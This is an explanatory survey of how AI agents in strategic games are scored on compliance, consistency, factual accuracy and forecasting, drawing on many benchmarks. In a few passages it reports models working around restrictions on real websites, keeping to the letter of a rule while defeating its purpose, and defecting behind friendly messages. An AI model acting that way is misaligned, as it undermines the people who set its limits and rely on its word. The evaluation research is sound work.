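# Scoring AI Agents in Strategic Settings on Compliance, Logical Consistency, Factual Correctness and Consequence Prediction

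## Strategic settings, language-model agents and the four measures

A strategic setting is a situation in which the result of an agent's action depends on what other agents do. Chess, poker, price wars and border crises are all examples. A crossword isn't, because no other agent is making choices. Researchers now routinely put language models (programs that take in text and produce text) into such settings. Games are convenient tests, and developers have also begun testing models as shopkeepers and traders, where the other parties can resist what the model does.

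An evaluator can score a model in a game by its conduct as well as by its wins, using four measures. Compliance means keeping to the rules, instructions and limits that bind the agent. Logical consistency means that the agent's statements, reasons and actions don't conflict with one another, whether or not what it says is true. Factual correctness means that its claims about the rules and the present or past situation are true. Consequence prediction is how accurately it forecasts what will follow from an action. No standard test scores exactly these four, so the evidence comes from studies that measured one or more of them, often under other names.

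*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of planning puzzles, board games and negotiations, defines a game by its possible states, its starting state, each player's goal states and available actions, and a function *f* that determines the next state from all the players' actions. In a single-player puzzle, an agent can work out the next state from its own move, but in a game it must also forecast other players' moves, which is why consequence prediction is one of the four measures. A game is competitive if no two players share a goal state and cooperative if all their goals coincide. Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, mixes competition and cooperation.

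### How a model takes a turn

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's answer, calls any tools, keeps track of the state, and repeats the cycle.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament on freshly generated betting games, with turns in a typical format. The model gets the rulebook at the start. On each turn it gets what a player in its position could have observed so far and a menu of legal actions, and it replies with one action in a fixed format. When the harness could not parse a reply, it played a random legal move instead (for the worst model, on 0.33% of moves). Yao and colleagues were stricter. After an illegal move,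 the model could retry up to ten times before it lost the game. The same mistake can therefore lose a model the game in one test and barely affect its result in another, which matters for measuring compliance.

Some harnesses require more from an agent than a move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing, forecast the opponent's next action with a stated confidence, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. Because each forecast came before the opponent's move, Payne could check it against what the opponent did.

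An evaluator can therefore record five things per turn: the state the agent faced, its rationale (the reasoning it writes down before or with its action), any message to other players, the action, and the result. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) logged one row for every decision in five small card, dice and board games. Each row held the prompt, the legal moves, the action, any retries and the reward. It also held the model's stated belief about what the opponent was hiding, and the correct belief if the opponent were playing an equilibrium strategy (one that neither side can improve on alone).

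The rationale is text that the model produced, and it may have little to do with whatever produced the action. Kingston and colleagues asked for the agent's belief in a separate call. When the belief and the action disagreed, they reported that the two outputs were inconsistent and made no claim about what the model "really" believed. Evaluators using the four measures should be equally cautious about inferring a model's beliefs from its rationale.

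### A fishery with four faults

Suppose two fleets share a fishery, and a language model runs one of them. The catch limit is 10 tonnes per fleet each season, and the status report gives a stock of 60 tonnes. The model writes that the stock is 80 tonnes and that the catch should rise because the stock must recover. It also writes that it will take 12 tonnes and that the other fleet will stay at 10. The other fleet takes 18.

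That turn contains four faults, and a checker needs different evidence to catch each one. Taking 12 tonnes breaks the limit, which is a fault of compliance, and the checker needs the rule to catch it. "It must recover, so the catch should rise" is a fault of logical consistency, which the checker can find from the agent's words alone. The 80 tonnes is a fault of factual correctness, which the checker can find by comparing the figure with the status report. The forecast of 10 is a fault of consequence prediction because it missed by 8 tonnes, and nobody could have scored it until the season closed.

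Each fault can also occur alone. Suppose the agent's fleet caught 9 tonnes last season and does need income, and the other fleet will catch 18 whatever happens.

| Only fault | Stock the agent states | Its reasoning | Its catch | Its forecast for the other fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 t | The stock must recover, so the catch should fall | 8 t | 18 t |
| Compliance | 60 t | The fleet needs income, so the catch should rise | 12 t | 18 t |
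| Logical consistency | 60 t | The stock must recover, so the catch should rise | 10 t | 18 t |
| Factual correctness | 80 t | The stock must recover, so the catch should fall | 8 t | 18 t |
| Consequence prediction | 60 t | The stock must recover, so the catch should fall | 8 t | 10 t |

The table separates the four measures a bit too neatly. A strict reader might take "so the catch should rise" as a forecast that heavier fishing will help the stock, and mark the agent down on two measures. Still, the table shows that the four measures are different in principle, because an agent can get any three right and the fourth wrong.

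Now score the season by tonnes landed. The turn with all four faults brings in 12 tonnes and the faultless one brings in 8.

### What a win rate leaves out

Tonnes landed is an outcome score, which measures how well the agent did, as wins, profit and survival do. Outcome scores are easy to collect and hard to dispute, and sometimes they separate models very well. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, 15 models each started with $80,000, and their average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. Shadarevian and colleagues found that chips won on their 50 games predicted how models would do on games they had never played. Any criticism of outcome scores therefore needs to be specific.

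One limitation of win rates is that every model can get the same score. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 at Connect Four, with ten games against each opponent. All three models won every game against a player that moved at random and lost every game to a search program that picks moves by simulating how the game might continue. The length of the games gives a weak ranking, since Gemini 3.1 Pro lasted 13.9 moves on average before losing and GLM-5.2 lasted 6.2. Yao and colleagues had a similar result with an older generation of models, which lost every game of Connect Four and chess to the solvers. In chess, however, the share of moves that were among the solver's top three ranged from 25.4% to 52.8%, so the models' quality of play differed widely.

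Outcomes also barely distinguish the strongest models. On the games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, five frontier models all broke even against perfect play. Scoring each decision by how much value it gave up still revealed a difference. As a group, the frontier models made decisions that gave up no value 98% of the time on the easiest third of the games and 93% on the hardest third, while GPT-6 Astra stayed at 98.6% or better throughout.

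Then there is luck. As Kingston and colleagues point out, a bad decision at poker still wins its share of hands. Their per-decision log turned up something that a win rate would have buried. They tested three small open models, and looked at the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy varies its move with the situation. In 10 of these the model played the same action whatever it saw. (That was with the models always giving their single most likely answer. A little randomness in the sampling removed most such cases, so the finding is about models and settings together.)

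A win rate can also hide differences between conditions. In Payne's crises, GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games, but it lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its forecasts in the games without a deadline were decent, missing by 97 points on average on an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000. Gemini 3 Flash missed by 149 and won one of its four such games. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, and it kept answering them with restraint. These are very few games, and all three models are now old, but they show that an agent can forecast decently and still keep losing. Similar win rates can also hide differences in how quickly players reach them. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people and the stronger models ended up winning at similar rates against scripted opponents, but the models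 reached those rates sooner.

Finally, the win rate often partly measures compliance. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test on Chinese chess, counts an invalid or missing move as a loss. In one setting, Qwen 3.7 Max won more than most models even though it lost 25.5% of its trials this way, while GPT-5.5 lost none this way. Someone who saw only the wins would underestimate how well Qwen plays and wouldn't know what to fix. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, also made rule violations forfeit the match. They report a correlation of −0.95 across 12 models between how often a model overspent its budget and how often it won, and read this as evidence that good resource management wins games. That may be true, but if overspending forfeits the match, the scoring rule itself produces a good part of the correlation.

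### From one score to several

Researchers had found that a single score was too limited for evaluating language models before they began testing them in games. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, such as question answering and summarization. It applied seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The paper argues that most benchmarks put accuracy first and leave other measures to separate datasets, which hides the trade-offs between them. In one example, a model that answered 72.6% of questions about stories correctly, the third-best result, fell to 38.9% when the text was altered with changes such as typos.

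*MAgIC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in strategic settings. Models played two social deduction games (in which players work out who is hiding what) and three games from game theory, always against GPT-4. Each model got a win rate and seven other scores: judgement, reasoning, deception, self-awareness, cooperation, coordination and rationality. These scores only partly overlap with the four measures. "Reasoning" is the share of correct deductions about other players' roles and beliefs, which is closer to factual correctness than to logical consistency, and none of the seven is compliance. Xu and colleagues plotted each model's seven scores as a polygon. Models with bigger polygons won more, which they took as validation. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the deception score is largely a count of games won in the hidden role, and those games also count towards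 the win rate.

A year after HELM, however, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) dropped calibration, robustness and fairness from their own test in *HELM Lite*. They dropped calibration because many newer models no longer exposed the probabilities needed to compute it. They dropped robustness and fairness because, in the simple form they had used, both scores mostly rose and fell with accuracy. The second reason is a fair challenge to any set of measures, including these four, because there is little reason to measure two scores that always move together. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

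Scoring an agent's conduct, unlike counting its wins, requires a rubric and a judge. A rubric is a written guide to what earns each mark on each measure. The judge applies it, and may be a person, a program or another language model. In the fishery, a program can check the 12 tonnes against the limit, but a person or language model has to read the sentence about recovery. The rubric's writer decides which qualities get separate marks. *Revac* (2026), which describes an agent for the party game Mafia, used a language model to grade the agent's explanations with a single mark from 0 to 5 that covered logical soundness, use of evidence, spotting contradictions and avoiding made-up facts. A reader can't tell from a score of 3 whether the agent reasoned badly or relied on false premises.

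A capability profile lists an agent's scores on several measures separately. The three profiles below use invented numbers for agents that have each run a fleet for many seasons. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Agent | Compliance | Logical consistency | Factual correctness | Consequence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
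| R | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

P almost always keeps to the catch limit but predicts the other fleet's behavior poorly. Q's performance is moderate on all four measures. R argues well from true premises and predicts the other fleet's catch nearly as well as Q, but it breaks the rules far more often than P.

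## Compliance: keeping to rules and instructions

P's compliance score of 0.98 and R's score of 0.60 mean little unless the evaluator states which rules the scores cover and how many chances each agent had to break them. An agent must follow several kinds of rules at once, and each kind needs a different check.

| Kind of rule | How the fishery agent might break it | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
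| Output format | It writes "ten or so" where the harness expects a number | A program that parses replies |
| Legal moves | It sends boats to a zone that isn't on the map | The game's own rules engine |
| Instructions from a user or operator | It fishes hard after the owner told it to be cautious | The instruction, and a view of what it asks for |
| Resource limits | It lands 12 tonnes against a limit of 10 | A running account |
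| Outside law and norms | It rams a rival's boat, which the game allows | The law, and a judge who can apply it |

The kinds overlap a little (a game could treat 12 tonnes as an illegal move), but they are worth separating because a model can be good at one and bad at another. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave models three options on each turn: ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or move. The model had to reply with the exact name of the action. Across 76 models, the reply format caused more trouble than the rules of chess. Replies with no usable action came up about 123 times per 1,000 moves, and illegal moves about 75 times.

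A model can also follow a game's rules but not its instructions. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six older models on 480 hand-built positions from Ludo, a dice game in which each player races four pieces home. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose an illegal move less than 1% of the time, but it played more aggressively when the prompt told it to play safely. In positions that offered either a capture or a safe square, it captured 88% of the time with that instruction and 66% without it.

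### Counting violations

The usual measure is a violation rate. Let *v* be 1 each time the agent breaks a rule and 0 each time it keeps it. Over *N* opportunities,

violation rate = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ) / *N*

Yuan and colleagues define their rule violation rate this way, where *N* is the number of opening plans a model proposes. For their over-budget ratio, they divide by the number of turns instead, so it also covers revised plans.

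The choice of *N* can change the result greatly. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. One was Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to a teammate and may not use a word that is on the board. In the final stage, players gave 339 illegal clues in 879 games, so 38.6% of games had a violation. But four agents play in each game, and only about 10% of the 3,237 individual performances on record included an illegal clue. Games averaged 6.5 turns, so about 6% of turns had a violation. All three figures are correct, but someone who compares one test's 6% of turns with another's 38.6% of games will get the ranking wrong.

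The share of games with at least one violation also grows with the length of the game. If an agent breaks a rule on 1% of its moves, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in *n* moves is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 33% for a 40-move game and 63% for a 100-move game.

A subtler problem is that many turns give the agent no real chance to break the rule in question. In Ludo, a piece must reach the finish by an exact roll, so a move that would overshoot is illegal. Qwen-Plus made illegal moves in 4% of Jain and Kumar's positions overall, but in 43% of those designed to tempt it into overshooting. The average is low because most of the other positions never tested the exact-roll rule.

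An average also depends on which models it includes. Kolasani and colleagues report that instruction errors (unusable replies, illegal moves and endless loops of requests) ended 71.9% of games for ordinary models and 24.4% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those averages seem to include 35 models that lost every game this way. Among the 44 models that managed at least a draw, the per-model results average about 41% for ordinary models and 9% for reasoning models. Reasoning models still have the lower rate, but both rates are well below the reported averages.

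### How the interface changes the score

Jain and Kumar withheld the list of legal moves, so a model had to work them out by applying the rules. Shadarevian and colleagues printed a menu of legal actions every turn, so a model only had to copy an item from it. The two tests therefore measure different skills. Even the worst model in the menu test rarely needed a fallback move, but the models in that test were also much newer, so the menu can't be the only reason.

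Kolasani and colleagues varied the interface while keeping the model fixed, with 30 games per setting against an opponent that moved at random. Their score is 50 when wins equal losses and 100 when the model wins every game. Without the option to ask for legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 63 to 37 and o4-mini from 95 to 87. Random opponents didn't checkmate any reasoning model in the standard games, so most of the new losses presumably came from illegal moves. In another test, they put the board and the legal moves in the prompt so that the model only had to move, which raised o4-mini from 73 to 97. o4-mini had lost no games to instruction errors in the standard setup, so the improvement came from turning draws into wins. A clumsy interface can evidently hurt a model's play without causing any violations.

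Retries have a large effect as well. Suppose an agent gives an invalid reply 10% of the time. If one invalid reply loses the game, it will lose about 98% of 40-move games. If it gets three attempts per move, and its errors are independent, it will lose about 4%. (Real errors often aren't independent. A model that has misunderstood a rule will probably misunderstand it again a second later.)

The four games in *MINDGAMES* each handled invalid actions differently:

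| Game | Games with an error | Most common error | What an invalid action leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (three players choose whether to cooperate) | 0% | None recorded | The environment plays "cooperate" instead |
| Colonel Blotto (two players divide troops among battlefields) | 8.5% | Invalid input | One retry, then a loss |
| Codenames | 38.6% | Illegal clue | An immediate loss |
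| Secret Mafia (six players with hidden roles) | 50.3% | Invalid move | For votes, one retry and then elimination; for special roles, silent correction |

The 0% is an artefact, as the paper acknowledges. An agent that produced gibberish in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma would also score 0% and would look like an unusually trusting player. It would do badly, since a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing, and readers would blame its strategy.

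Ending the game has the opposite drawback, because it gives the opponent a win. In Colonel Blotto, an agent called Corleone came fourth among the small models, with 73 wins in 183 games. Its opponents forfeited 71 games, so it won about two by playing. Another agent, Odyssean, forfeited 77 of its 79 games. In Secret Mafia, the top small-model agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, and an opponent made one in 129 of them. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests that if more than about 30% of games contain an error, and the typical broken-off game ends before half its expected length, the ranking measures robustness to other agents' failures rather than strategic skill.

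### Following the rules and playing well

Jain and Kumar compared each model's choices with those of a search program that looks a couple of moves ahead and averages over the possible dice rolls.

| Model | Illegal moves | Agreement with the search program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% | 46% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 40% |
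| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 46% |

DeepSeek-Chat and Haiku both followed the rules almost perfectly, but they played opposite strategies, a difference that compliance scores don't measure. After rolling a six, a player may bring a new piece onto the board or advance an old one. DeepSeek-Chat brought out a new piece 88% of the time, and Haiku advanced an old one 95% of the time. When the choice was between finishing a piece and capturing an opponent's, Haiku finished 88% of the time and DeepSeek-Chat always captured. The search program always brings out the new piece and always finishes, so each model usually followed a good strategy in only one of the two situations.

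The last row needs some care because Jain and Kumar compute their measures of playing style on legal answers only. This keeps compliance and strategy apart, but it also excludes the positions where a model does worst. For example, Qwen2.5-7B "always" finished a piece when it could have captured instead, but this describes only 16 of the 40 such positions, because the other 60% of its answers were illegal.

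Keeping to resource limits seems more closely tied to success. In the three games that Yuan and colleagues built, a model spends a fixed budget on units or skills. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini never overspent. DeepSeek-R1 overspent on 9% of turns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 21% and Qwen-Plus on 51%, and the heavy overspenders lost most of their matches. But overspending forfeited the match, so these results don't show how well Qwen-Plus would have played within its budget. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of a breach, so a plan that is one coin over budget counts the same as one that costs double the budget.

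All of these models are now old. Among newer ones, GPT-5.5 lost no trials to invalid or missing moves in the Chinese chess test described earlier, while Qwen 3.7 Max lost many. So when that test ran, only some recent models could reliably produce legal moves.

### Scoring law apart from tactics

Compliance with law from outside the game is the hardest kind to score, because the game itself doesn't flag violations. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The model commands one side and writes a plan. A rubric then awards up to 10 points for decision quality: three for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The rubric doesn't cover civilians or the law, so a plan that shells a hospital could in principle get full marks.

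Li and colleagues score legal compliance separately, with two measures. The compliance score is the share of opportunities to break international humanitarian law (the law on how wars may be fought) in which the model's plan was lawful. The constraint identification rate is the share of applicable legal constraints that the model mentioned. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0% on compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 82.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 31.0%. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which applied checklists written by military lawyers and decided by majority vote. Because the judges were also being scored, small differences near the top are somewhat suspect.

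Li and colleagues compressed the small models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Qwen3.5-4B's decision quality fell from 0.19 to 0.15, while its compliance score fell much more sharply, from 38.5% to 14.5%. Scoring the two separately was useful because a single score for "good plans" would have hidden this difference.

### Hard cases

Suppose the fishery agent lands 12 tonnes when the limit is 10. It may have misread the limit as 12, which also counts against factual correctness, or it may have written "the limit is 10, but nobody checks". The compliance score should count both, since the excess catch is the same. But the two need different remedies, so it helps to record whether the agent stated the rule correctly before breaking it.

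Li and colleagues argue that most of the violations they found were innocent, because the models that identified more constraints also complied more. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same pattern would appear if small models were simply worse at everything. A more direct test would count the cases in which a model named a constraint and then broke it. Even that count would be evidence about the model's text, not its intentions, for the reasons given earlier about rationales.

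An agent can also obey the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose. If the limit is 10 tonnes a season, the agent might land 10 on the last day of one season and 10 more the next morning. A program that checks the limit will find nothing wrong. The worry also applies outside games. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, and in most of those cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An evaluator who cares about a rule's purpose has to write that purpose into the rubric beforehand, or the judge will invent one after seeing what the agent did.

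Instructions can also conflict. In Ludo positions that offer a choice between a capture and a safe square, Jain and Kumar's search program captures 98% of the time, so an agent told both to win and to play safely can't fully follow both instructions. Unless the evaluator has said which instruction comes first, the score measures whether the agent guessed the evaluator's priorities. WARBENCH's compliance score puts the law ahead of the mission, so an unlawful plan loses marks however effective it is.

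Finally, an agent can comply by doing nothing. For example, a fishing fleet that stays in port can't exceed its catch limit. In Kolasani and colleagues' chess experiments, an old version of GPT-4 played 33 games against an opponent that moved at random. It made no instruction errors, but it drew 97% of the games by reaching the move limit.

Refusals raise the same problem. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4% of the WARBENCH scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 declined 8.1%, and their compliance scores cover only the scenarios they answered. Their scores would be roughly 91% and 93% if refusals counted as lawful decisions, or 72% and 85% if they counted as failures. Both estimates assume that the refused scenarios held as many legal constraints as the rest. Neither convention is obviously right, because refusing to plan an attack may be desirable but doesn't show skill at planning lawful ones. Li and colleagues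 report the refusal rate in its own column, which seems the best solution.

### Is compliance a condition of entry?

One could argue that compliance is a qualification to play, which an agent either has or lacks, rather than an ability that comes in degrees. Kolasani and colleagues use it roughly this way. They call their games against a random opponent a "gating mechanism", and only promising models went on to face a chess engine. There is a good case for this, because an illegal chess move doesn't count as a move, and a test full of them measures very little about chess. Jain and Kumar's Ludo results also fit, since extra compliance did not indicate which agent played better.

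Other software can also make up for an agent's poor compliance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32 against the random opponent, and only 62% of its games reached a natural end. Kolasani and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write the final reply after reading suggestions from DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini. With this setup, every game reached a natural end and the score rose to 63. Neither of the other models scored as high alone (GPT-4.1 scored 44 and GPT-4.1 mini 30), so DeepSeek-R1 had probably been choosing decent moves but failing to submit them properly.

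This argument works for output format and legal moves, where a failure stops the test from measuring anything else. Even there, the gate has to test the rules that the agent finds difficult. Qwen-Plus would pass a gate set at 5% illegal moves but would still overshoot the finish whenever that was possible.

The argument is much weaker for instructions, budgets and law. No model in WARBENCH complied every time, so every model would fail a strict gate, and a looser one would hide differences that matter. An evaluator can still use compliance as a pass mark within a total score, but should publish the compliance rate alongside the score. With a pass mark of 80%, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both pass, although Gemini's plans broke the law nearly twice as often.

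## Logical consistency: whether statements, reasons and actions fit together

An evaluator checks logical consistency by comparing two or more of the agent's own commitments: what it asserted, the reasons it gave, the forecasts and promises it made, and what it then did. Unlike a compliance check, this doesn't require a rule set by someone else. Commitments can conflict in four ways.

| What should hold | How the fishery agent might fail | What a checker compares |
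|---|---|---|
| The rationale doesn't contradict itself | It writes that the stock is shrinking and, two sentences later, that the stock is growing | Claims within one rationale |
| Equivalent questions get matching answers | It gives a 70% chance that the other fleet will exceed its limit and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't | Answers to separate questions |
| The conclusion follows from the reasons | It writes that the stock must recover, so the catch should rise | Reasons and conclusion |
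| The action matches the conclusion or promise | It decides on 8 tonnes, tells the other fleet so, and lands 10 | Words and actions |

A judge can test a rationale for contradictions by splitting it into claims and looking for any that can't all be true. Comparing the claims only in pairs can miss contradictions. Suppose the agent writes that the stock shrinks whenever the two fleets together land more than 25 tonnes, that they will land 30 this season, and that the stock will hold steady. Any two of these claims are compatible, but the three can't all be true. Ten claims make 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more, so it is easier to have a judge read the whole rationale and score it. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *M3-BENCH* with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored rationales on several qualities, including internal consistency.

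### Probabilities that don't add up

Probabilities allow a more precise test, because the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must sum to 1. The fishery agent's answers, 0.7 and 0.5, sum to 1.2, so they are inconsistent.

An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent in this way can be made to lose money if it treats them as fair prices for bets. It will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the other fleet exceeds its limit, and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the fleet doesn't. A trader sells it both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the other fleet does. (If the probabilities had summed to 0.8, the trader would have bought both tickets from the agent for $0.80 and made the same profit.) A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities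 allows no Dutch book exactly when a single probability distribution fits them all.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in three places. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, a narrower event can't be likelier than a broader one that contains it, and an event and its opposite must sum to 1. It treats the result as a yes or no, since a trader with a guaranteed profit can make it as large as they like by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, cap the total stake at one unit, so that the profit measures how incoherent the answers are:

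incoherence = max over bets *b* (with Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1) of min over outcomes *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, *b*ᵢ is the trader's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The trader picks the bets that maximize its worst-case gain. With the fishery agent, the trader bets half a unit against each event and gains 0.10 either way. This gain equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, since lowering them to 0.6 and 0.4 moves each by 0.10.

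Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. They asked 14 such questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date, each in a fresh session. In one case the answers were 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two combined, although the first two sum to 0.7833.

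The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 0.199 is as bad as assigning probabilities that sum to 1.4 to an event and its opposite. Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

How the questions were asked also mattered a lot. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost vanished. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", increased it, in some cases by a factor of ten. Across five repeats, 95% of the model's answers were identical, so randomness wasn't the main cause of the incoherence. Two agents' coherence scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluator questioned both in the same way.

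Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran the simplest version of the test on agents that influence one another. Each simulated agent receives a claim, the probability it previously gave the claim and its neighbors' probabilities, then replies with a new probability. To test a reply, Imel and Qi rewrote the claim as its opposite, replaced every probability *p* in the prompt with 1 − *p*, left any evidence unchanged and asked again in a separate call. Consistent replies would sum to 1, but on 2,304 states from a running simulation, the paired replies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, summed to 1.18 on average.

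Averages can hide errors because a pair that sums to 1.3 cancels out one that sums to 0.7. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the sums of Qwen's pairs were too high by 0.19 on average, but the average absolute error was 0.33.

To test whether any rewording would cause similar discrepancies, Imel and Qi built 24 small worlds with exactly two possible outcomes (for example, a token is either red or blue) and compared the effect of flipping the claim with that of paraphrasing it. For Qwen and two other small models, flipping the claim caused discrepancies two to ten times as large as paraphrasing did. Still, when the models were given evidence, about three quarters of Qwen's and Llama-3.2-3B's pairs summed to exactly 1.

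The errors carried over into later rounds. With all three models, two populations of agents that started as mirror images no longer mirrored each other after five rounds. Averaging each reply with the complement of its partner forces the pair to sum to 1, but it didn't reliably make the agents right. By the last round, averaging beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

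Neither study had models compete, but their test would be easy to use in games. Payne's models already forecast the opponent's next action and state their confidence, so an evaluator could also ask them, in a separate call, how likely the forecast is to be wrong. The evaluator could then score the two answers without waiting for the opponent to move.

### From reasons to decision to action

An agent in a game can also make a decision that doesn't follow from its reasons, or take an action that doesn't match its decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured these two failures separately in simulated Texas Hold'em poker, using three models that are now old (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner).

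To test the step from decision to action, Wang had each agent state its decision on a tagged line of its own and then submit its action. The two disagreed 0.7% of the time for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek. Wang also tried finding the decision with a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call". By that measure, Haiku's words and actions disagreed 26.4% of the time and Flash-Lite's 22.0%. (DeepSeek returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the program had almost nothing to search.)

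Most of that difference comes from the search program. Agents weigh several actions before choosing one, and when the text contained several matching phrases, the program tended to pick the last. If an agent writes "I should raise. With a weaker hand it would be best to call" and then raises, the program records the decision as a call and reports a false mismatch. It also found no decision in 49% of Haiku's replies and 24% of Flash-Lite's. The tagged figures may slightly understate mismatches, because the agent writes the tag just before its action and has little chance to change course in between.

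To show whether its decision followed from its reasons, the agent wrote out its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which a call breaks even), a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It wrote out the rule, which required a raise, but then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

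Haiku misapplied the rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%), compared with 3.1% for DeepSeek. All but one of the 218 errors were towards caution, which Wang takes as a sign that the model could do the arithmetic but was hedging. When the rule calls for a raise, however, the only possible error is towards caution, so this figure partly reflects how often the rule called for one. Better evidence of hedging is that, in a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%.

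However, the prompt supplied the wording of Haiku's rule. Departing from the rule conflicts with what Haiku wrote, but an evaluator could equally call it a failure to follow instructions. It might also be decent poker, because the rule only roughly approximates ideal play.

Agents can fail in a similar way outside games. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired agents' decisions with factual questions about the same situation. For every strong system, the largest source of error was the step from identifying the facts to acting on them.

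### What agents do, think and say

Most strategic settings let agents talk to one another, which adds promises to their commitments. Xie and colleagues put 11 models and 50 people through 24 games and scored what each player did, what it thought (according to its written rationale) and what it said. For promises, they compute

promise-keeping = 1 − (promises broken / promises made)

An agent that makes four promises and breaks one scores 0.75. An agent that makes no promises gets a perfect score, because the formula then divides by 1 instead of 0.

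In one example, Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. It cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Its messages stayed friendly but made no clear promise about the last round, so defecting didn't break one. The defection was easier to foresee from its rationales, where the judge's score for self-interest rose from 34 out of 100 in the first three rounds to 63 in the next six and 94 in the last.

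Xie and colleagues also compare the three views by taking the standard deviation of their scores, which is 0 when all three are equal. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 92 for its actions, 97 for its reasoning and 72 for its communication, a standard deviation of 0.108, compared with 0.029 for people. The paper concludes that people are more consistent than models. This was true in a simplified poker game, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma Claude Opus 4.5 was more consistent than people, with a standard deviation of 0.012.

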